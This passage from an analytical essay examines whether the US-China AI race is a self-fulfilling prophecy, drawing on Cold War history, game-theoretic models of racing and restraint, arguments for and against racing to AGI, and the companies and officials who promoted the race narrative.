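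Snyder's interest groups appear in this story. In early 1960, working from the same evidence, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for the budget. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap against the Republican administration in the 1960 election. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped them all by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

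They did believe in it, and after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, by Bird and Bird's count. Some response was reasonable, since the Soviet missile was real and American bombers were vulnerable on the ground. But the build-up continued after 1961, when satellite photographs and a well-placed spy in the Soviet Union showed that the missile gap was a myth. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

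McNamara also said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. There is some evidence for this. In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly because so few of the missiles on Soviet soil could reach the United States. After that crisis the Soviet Union built ICBMs quickly, and by 1970 it had more than the United States. But it would have built many of these anyway. Stoertz found that Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs while they developed better ones. Nobody knows how many of the later missiles were built in response to the American Minuteman.

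The missile gap is a less clear example of a self-fulfilling belief than people often suggest. The forecast of a Soviet lead in 1961 never came true. But the vaguer belief that the two countries were in a race to build missiles did become true, probably in part because of that forecast.

### The German bomb

The wartime race for an atomic bomb fits Merton's pattern even less well. Many of the scientists who pressed for the American bomb project, such as Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. But in June 1942 the German government decided not to make an all-out effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the government needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

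The fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but it wasn't self-fulfilling, because Germany didn't speed up in response. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American scientists were still right to press ahead, given how little they knew at the time. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the American one, kept working.

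The project did contribute to a race with a different country, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole its secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, years earlier than it otherwise could have. This may be the more worrying precedent for AI, because a country that hurries to beat one rival may mainly help another catch up.

### When restraint is the mistake

This assumes that the rival is acting out of fear. If it is acting out of ambition, holding back may be the worst thing to do. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis called these two views the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, threats frighten a rival that would otherwise have been content with what it had, and reassurance calms it. In the deterrence model, a rival that wants more reads concessions as weakness and keeps demanding them until somebody stops it. People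 who favour the spiral model often point to the years before the First World War, while those who favour the deterrence model point to 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, only for him to occupy Prague six months later.

Many Americans apply the deterrence model to China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that agreements with China would do little to reduce the rivalry and would probably hurt the United States more. It says that China has taken the benefits of past trade agreements while using its national power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations. If that's right, an American government that slowed its AI companies to reassure Beijing would only lose ground.

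Both models predict that the rival will arm, so its arming doesn't show which model is right. It is more useful to look at when the rival armed and what it did when its opponent held back. Germany began to rearm in earnest in 1933, well before Britain did, so British rearmament can't have been the cause. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons both when the United States built them and when it cut them. If Brown was right, much of the Soviet effort had causes other than American building, which counts against McNamara's view of the 1960s.

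Private records are better evidence of a government's motives than speeches, because a government planning an attack will say in public that it is afraid. Historians can often read such records decades later, but policymakers have to decide without them. Policymakers can still test a rival's motives by making offers that a frightened government would want to accept and an ambitious one would not, such as limits on both sides with inspections. But a frightened government may also refuse because it fears the inspectors are spies.

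A government may also be both ambitious and frightened. China's leaders could want to overtake the United States and also fear that it will cripple them first. Pressure would then deter some of their actions and provoke others, and each model would explain part of the result.

### What a critic has to show

The charge that the AI race is self-fulfilling is now common. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Yet in the same collection Harding accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI. Her two statements are consistent only if the prophecy is about more than competition, such as a fight in which one side must lose. Anyone who makes the charge must first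 say which belief they mean, because "China wants a strong AI industry" could easily be true while "China is rushing to build superintelligence before we do" is false.

They then have to show four things about that belief:

1. It was false or unsupported when people first acted on it. What happened later can't settle this, because by then a self-fulfilling belief and a true one look the same. The evidence has to come from the time, from what China was building and planning and what Americans could have known about it. "Unsupported" is there because a rival may not have made up its mind. Biggs doubts that it makes sense to ask whether a restless crowd was "really" peaceful before the police charged.

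2. It changed what governments or companies did. People often give a popular reason for something they wanted to do anyway. Biggs raises this doubt about one of Merton's own cases. Merton thought that white Americans denied Black children a decent education because they believed them to be less intelligent. Biggs suspects that hatred and fear came first and the belief served as an excuse, in which case correcting the belief would have changed little.

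3. The rival responded to that change in behaviour. It isn't enough for its effort to have grown afterwards. There should be some sign of a connection, such as a programme aimed at exactly the goods that the other side had cut off, or officials who gave the restrictions as their reason when they had no obvious motive to mislead.

4. The rival would not have acted that way otherwise. This is the hardest to show, because nobody can rerun history with a different belief in it. Sometimes events come close. White trade unionists in the United States used to exclude Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton replied that they broke strikes because the unions kept them out of other work, and pointed to the industries where unions had since let them in. Strikebreaking by Black workers there had almost disappeared.

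No such comparison exists for the United States and China, because there is only one of each. The closest substitutes are China's plans from before the United States acted and its behaviour in technologies where the United States did nothing. These can show a difference of degree. If China would have competed anyway, but more slowly or with less secrecy, the belief worsened a rivalry it did not create.

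## When does fear decide whether rivals race?

A government's fear of its rival matters only if the government would act differently without that fear. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can work out exactly when that is so. They give each outcome a number for how much a player wants it, then compare the choices. Nobody has measured these numbers for the United States and China, so any values used are only illustrative. Small changes to them can make fear decisive or irrelevant.

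### Three games

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race for AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. A country that races alone gets 3, because it gains a lead but spends money and takes on risk. If both race, each gets 2, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back.

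Racing has the higher average payoff for a country that sees more than a one-third chance that the other will race. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back does at least as well when 4p is at least 2 + p, so p has to be at least two thirds.

A country that sees a 75% chance of its rival holding back should therefore hold back too, since that is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75. At 60% it should race, for 2.6 rather than 2.4. The technology and the rival's real intentions can be the same in both cases. If a story about a race lowers trust from 75% to 60% on both sides, both will race, as each feared the other would, and each will end up with 2 instead of 4.

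If American politicians keep saying that their country is racing, Chinese officials will expect less restraint from the United States. American officials who realise this must then expect less restraint from China. This can happen even if neither country thinks the other is aggressive.

If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Reassurance won't stop a country from racing, because even if it trusts its rival completely, it will race to take advantage of it rather than to protect itself.

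A race narrative could still do harm, because it shapes beliefs about the prize as well as about the rival. Officials who come to believe that the winner takes everything may act as if the payoff from racing alone were 5 when it is really 3. Someone would have to persuade them that the prize is smaller than they think, because better relations with the rival wouldn't correct that mistake.

In the final case, racing alone is again worth 3, but mutual racing risks a catastrophe for both sides and is worth −1. Racing is then worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is always 1 less than holding back, so restraint is the better choice even for a country that is sure its rival will race.

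| Outcome for one country | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When it should hold back | if p is at least 2/3 | never | always |

The last column assumes that a country can avoid the catastrophe by staying out of the race. This is plausible if the danger is a war between two rivals arming as fast as they can, but less so if the danger is losing control of a superintelligence, which one racer could do alone. In that case the 0 would also have to be lower, and racing might again be the better response to a rival that races.

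In at least one laboratory experiment, people behaved roughly as the assurance game would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a larger immediate payoff, but each player who chose it accumulated a risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on their opponents' actions and on fear of falling behind, not just on their appetite for risk. This is weak evidence about governments, and each player's risk was private, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides.

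### Arming a little at a time

Countries rarely make one choice between racing and holding back. They usually adjust their plans as they see what the other side has built. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described this with a pair of equations. If x is one country's level of arms and y is the other's, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two countries add arms. The number k measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The number g stands for grievance or ambition, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

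The build-up stops when both right-hand sides are zero. Because the equations are symmetric, both countries stop at the same level, g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 1, that level is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is greater than 1, both countries' arms grow without limit.

Grievance alone would give each country one unit of arms. When k is 0.5, each country adds half a unit in response to its rival's first unit, then a quarter in response to that half, and its total approaches 2. When k is 0.9, the additions shrink more slowly and the total approaches 10. When k is above 1, each addition is larger than the one before.

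A race narrative could raise k by making officials treat every new data centre or model as a bid for dominance that they must answer. It could raise g by convincing them that the rival is hostile whatever it builds. When k is 0.5, doubling g doubles the level at which arms settle, from 2 to 4. But raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a build-up that levels off into one that never does. The same speeches may therefore do much more harm when the rivals are already nervous.

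Lowering a, the restraint imposed by cost, is as dangerous as raising k. With k at 0.5, cutting a from 1 to 0.6 raises the level from 2 to 10. Governments usually feel the cost of weapons because weapons earn nothing, but customers and investors pay for much of the AI build-up. Cost is therefore probably a weaker restraint on AI than it was on battleships.

A runaway race also requires both countries to react. If they react with different strengths, their arms grow without limit only when the product of their k values exceeds the product of their a values. A country whose rival ignores it will build more than it needs and then stop. Rendall and colleagues think that so far only Washington has been promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If they are right, the story could start a spiral only if Beijing reacts to what the United States builds.

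### Why knowing more can be worse

The countries in Richardson's model never think ahead, and their race has no finishing line. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one of several teams builds the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

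Some of the results are what one would expect. The race is safer when μ is high, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners, and when enmity is low. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. The surprise is that information usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

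| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's strength has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would improve its chances, but would also add risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. With these numbers, the gain only just matches the loss, so the team has no reason to cut safety. But a team that knows it is weak will rarely win by being careful, so it takes the risk of cutting safety.

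When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close its rival is. If enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A leader that is 1 ahead is completely safe, while one that is 0.2 ahead cuts its safety level to 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the overall chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

During the missile gap, by contrast, the United States built too many missiles because it knew too little. Many American officials in the 1950s assumed the worst about their rival, while the uninformed teams in the model assume that theirs is probably average. The model also deals with information about how capable a rival is, not about whether it is holding back. In an assurance game, a country that learns its rival is holding back can safely do the same. An inspection might provide both kinds of information, by showing that the rival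 is keeping its promise and that it is only a month behind.

### The case for racing to AGI

Some people accept that a race would be dangerous but still want the United States to race. The best-known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the premises of this view, then argues against it.

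The argument for racing assumes that somebody could build AGI soon. If AGI were fifty years away, a country could safely wait.

The next premise is that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. AGI could do the work of a huge number of scientists and engineers, including those who improve AI, so a lead of a few months might quickly become enormous. The leading country could then turn its technology into military power. Aschenbrenner compared this advantage to that of nuclear weapons.

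It must also matter a great deal who wins. An authoritarian state with such an advantage might dominate other countries and make its rule permanent, and any hostile state with one would be a grave threat.

The remaining premise is that a rival is already racing or is likely to start, so holding back would let the rival win. Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because each country would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

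Aschenbrenner also responded to people who worry about losing control of AGI, arguing that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety, while a country only a week ahead could not. Others add that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

The Armstrong model supports part of this argument, because in the model a leader is safest when it is furthest ahead. If China were certain to build AGI, the United States would be better off building it a year before China than a week before.

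In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but show how a government that knows the danger could still choose to race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. But the decision depends on their estimate of China, and if they put the chance of China going ahead at only 5%, they would be safer holding back.

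### The case against

The premise about a decisive advantage is the most doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country whose AI was at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Laggards can stay close by training their own models on a leader's outputs or by stealing the model itself. In 2025, AI companies were thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A rival really about to lose everything could also sabotage data centres.

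An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might still give one country a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on an assumption that also makes racing dangerous. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power that overcomes even nuclear deterrence, because gradual gains would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. A rival that saw such a leap coming would have good reason to attack first. The leap would also leave almost no time to learn how to control the AI. And the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy.

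This reply is strong against anyone who is sure the winner would dominate the world, but weaker against someone who puts the chance of that at, say, one in five and wants to race as insurance.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts a race faces three risks, including losing the race and provoking a war. At most one side can win, and it needn't be the one that started. Racing would also speed up military automation, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and add to the tension over Taiwan. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that looked harmless, but think it might if it saw an intelligence explosion under way. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

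Their third risk is that humanity loses control of AI altogether. Careful development takes longer, so a race favours whoever is least careful. Even governments that want to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone.

They also answer the argument that a lead buys time for safety. The argument holds only if the United States could reach superintelligence without being attacked, and could then intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead this way, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

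Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is meant to help developers decide when to stop, which is of little use if they feel they can't. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would also have half as long to work with each generation of models.

The lead argument also depends on someone being willing to slow down. People who persuaded a country to race by saying that a delay of a few months could be fatal have made it much harder to slow down.

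The premise that a rival will race matters most to the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that if one country raced, its rival would become more likely to race too. So if Chinese leaders had firmly decided to race, this argument would give the United States no reason to hold back.

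Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present their case as a series of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from mutual racing and 0 from restraint against a racer. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a country with any doubt about its rival should still race, because it gets as much from racing as from restraint if the rival holds back, and more if the rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise mutual restraint to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation. They don't estimate how likely that cooperation is.

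With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will. With Katzke and Futerman's, a one in nine chance is enough. The gap supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning against relying on their exact numbers, since both pairs of authors treat AI as an assurance game but disagree widely about how much trust it requires.

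### Which game is it?

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, shows when one game turns into the other. In its model, the first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Two countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

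A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and an assurance game if the loss is larger. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country keeps a one in four chance of being first. The gain is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the loss is 1, both countries will race. If it is 3, each will hold back when it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. So despite the paper's title, RAND finds that the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

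In this model, a country never does best by holding back when its rival races, because one racer is enough to expose both countries to the full danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

They also studied a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and countries earn returns from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the returns from ordinary AI are high, because each country then has more to lose if cheating ends the cooperation. Someone who convinces both governments that AGI is imminent could therefore weaken restraint without saying anything about either country's intentions.

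A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler test. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game is an assurance game whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much the countries need to trust each other. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and losing is as bad as winning is good, each country must think the other is at least 44% likely to hold back before holding back is its own better choice. If losing is five times as bad, that rises to 71%. Making people more afraid of losing can therefore start a race even when it doesn't change the kind of game.

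Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that includes all three games. They assume that a superintelligence built in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Take two equally capable countries, and count a safe victory as 1 and a defeat as 0. In the case where they are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

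| Cost of losing control | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | It depends on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear of the rival thus decides the outcome unless the danger seems very small or very large.

When one country is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard wouldn't help, since it isn't acting out of fear. This possibility is a reason to doubt that China would slow down if the United States did.

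Which game the United States and China are playing depends on how much the winner would gain and for how long, and how much going faster improves a country's chances. It also depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe, whether one racer is enough to cause it, and how close AGI is. The short leads of recent years suggest that the prize may be smaller than Aschenbrenner thought, but nobody has yet had a lead in AGI. Estimates of the danger are mostly expert guesses. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

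Governments act on their beliefs about the prize for winning, and those beliefs may differ. If American leaders think the winner takes everything, they will race whatever they expect China to do. Chinese leaders who would have preferred mutual restraint will see this and race too, so one government's mistake about the prize is enough to start a race.

In the game that theorists call deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The spread of AI through the economy may be a deadlock, because each country gains from it whatever the other does. Governments might see frontier models the same way if they expect large benefits and little danger from them. They would then compete even without fearing each other, and a change in rhetoric would not stop them.

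With so much unknown, some analysts look for policies that don't depend on the answer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This could make falling behind less dangerous, so restraint would require less trust. But China might see the new defences as part of a race.

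## Who spread the story of a race, and what did it change?

The story of an AI race could come true only by changing what governments and companies did. In the United States, executives, official commissions and politicians have promoted it since 2017, and many of them stood to gain if the government acted on it. The government often did what they asked, though it sometimes had other reasons for doing so.

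### From Schmidt's forecast to an AGI Manhattan Project

American fears of losing an AI race to China took hold in 2017, when China's government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by a research group critical of big technology companies, begins with this forecast. China had not overtaken the United States by 2025, though Schmidt could argue that his warning helped prevent it.

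Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar case in private. In 2017 he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that to keep up, OpenAI would need billions in government money, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

People had described AI as a race before China published its plan. For *Mainframes*, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as any kind of competition. The number of articles with such descriptions grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea simply to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate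 and the Defense Department. CSET called these findings provisional. Its count also mixes rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries, so it can't show when China became the main opponent.

In August 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chair and many industry insiders among its members. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. It asked for more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Technology companies could expect to win much of the money. But the commission also had a real reason to worry, since China had said publicly that it meant to lead in AI.

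Defence contractors made the same case to Congress. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale, which prepares training data for AI developers, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal the year before. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that either America or its adversaries will "own AI". His company won military contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

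After the release of ChatGPT, some promoters began to describe the prize as AGI rather than a stronger economy or army. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Congress had created the commission to look for dangers in the relationship with China, so its members had a professional reason to find one, but looking for them was also their job. The next year, Trump's AI Action Plan instead left the building of advanced AI to private companies and concentrated on removing rules, speeding up data centre construction and selling American technology abroad.

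### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The next day Wang ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan and a warning about China's growing abilities. Wang's company could profit from an AI war, but the warning looked well founded within a week, as Americans noticed how good R1 was.

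Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. After the real Sputnik, Americans greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. They could judge R1 more reliably, because anyone could download the model and test it. But they couldn't tell from the model's quality what its makers or their government were aiming for.

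Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared discussion of DeepSeek in the months after the release across US government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. American officials saw DeepSeek as a threat to contain. Xinhuanet celebrated it as a model that had unexpectedly put China in the lead. Reddit users talked about the share price of Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit and Zhihu users don't represent either country's public, but they seem to have cared less than their governments did about which nation was winning.

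Liu and Widder argue that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and that people then cite those measures as proof of the race. For example, the Chinese model R1 seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which might have raised doubts about building ever larger data centres. US officials instead took it as a reason to build faster. If they would have reacted the same way to a Chinese model that needed a lot of computing power, then almost any Chinese model could have justified building faster. The study compares what people said, so it can't show how much the government would have spent or restricted without talk of a race.

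In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on what became its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", released that July. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Trump has usually described the race as one that the United States is leading. In January 2026 he said that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated this half true because the American lead was large in chips but only a few months in models.

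In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay on the future of AI the day Meta launched a family of open-weight models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He wrote that Americans would be safer and richer if their country and its allies led in AI. He complained that building infrastructure was harder in America than in China and praised US limits on chip sales, according to Bloomberg's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026). He also warned that heavy-handed rules could make the country lose ground to China, as Jewish World Review noted. These positions suited Meta, which builds data centres and competes with Chinese companies to supply open-weight models. But the best open-weight models were in fact Chinese, and Zuckerberg had been warning about Chinese technology companies since at least 2018.

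On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He had political reasons not to slow the industry, because it plays a large part in the American stock market and its leaders gave generously to his inauguration. He may also have meant what he said, since he has repeated it in almost the same words for months.

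### Can people with a stake be right?

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. A Transformer article drawn from the paper acknowledges that some promoters of the idea are probably "true believers with legitimate concerns".

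Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false. Many of the people who know most about AI work for AI companies or advise them, so a government that ignored everyone with a stake would lose much of the expertise it needs. A financial interest can also be a sign of sincerity. After publishing the essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He now profits if people believe the essay, but someone who believed it would have made the same investments.

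People reveal more when they do something that costs them money. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the company had stopped serving any business, anywhere in the world, whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted countries. This suggests that Anthropic's fear of China is real, although its position also has commercial advantages. The tighter limits on chip exports that Amodei wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A column in The Daily Wire accuses the company of using a genuine danger to justify rules that would protect its own market position.

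Amodei has also rejected the most common race-based argument against regulation. In a statement published by Anthropic, he denied that California's SB 53, a law covering only the largest AI companies, was the real risk to American leadership. The law makes these companies publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported that exemption, which weakens the charge that it wants rules to crush small competitors.

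Yet companies that agree about the race tend to disagree about how to win it, and each usually favours policies that would help its own business. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which would let Nvidia sell more chips. Anthropic, which buys chips, wants to keep them from China. OpenAI wants easier access to copyrighted text, and Meta wants to build data centres more quickly. They may all be sincere about the rivalry, but a government should be more sceptical about the policies they propose.

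The critics have interests as well. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has paid for both work that spread the race narrative and work that attacks it. By Transformer's own account, the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

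### What Americans believe about the race

It is difficult to find out whether the story persuades people, because most surveys ask only what they already think. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, went further and ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults. They told participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then assigned people at random to read one of three short news articles or none:

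- One quoted a national security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- One quoted Musk and said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

Afterwards, participants said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

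The messages mostly changed little, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the report's chapter on the experiment. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on support for either policy. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. On average, participants weakly supported both policies, and those who favoured one were hardly less likely to favour the other.

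The experiment couldn't test whether race rhetoric is harmless, because everyone in it, including the people who read no article, had just heard that an arms race was beginning. It could only compare the effects of different messages about a race. The participants were also ordinary Americans who read at most one short article. Officials who hear the same message for years may react differently.

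Americans do seem to overestimate China. In the 2019 report, 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% said the same of their own country's. GovAI cites an estimate from the time that put China's AI capability at about half of America's. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), those who thought China was more advanced outnumbered those who chose the United States by three to one, though many weren't sure. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show how far opinion has moved. But the second result is striking, because Trump had spent much of that year saying America was ahead.

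A majority also want the United States to lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of a representative sample of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from wider feelings about China rather than about AI. This worry doesn't seem to affect what people download, since DeepSeek's app topped Apple's and Google's charts in early 2025.

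RAND concluded that the public agrees with the government that America must win. But it didn't ask people what they would give up to win, and the answers change when pollsters do ask. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose the rules. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even with the trade-off spelled out. In a survey by the same company a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to slow China's progress in AI.

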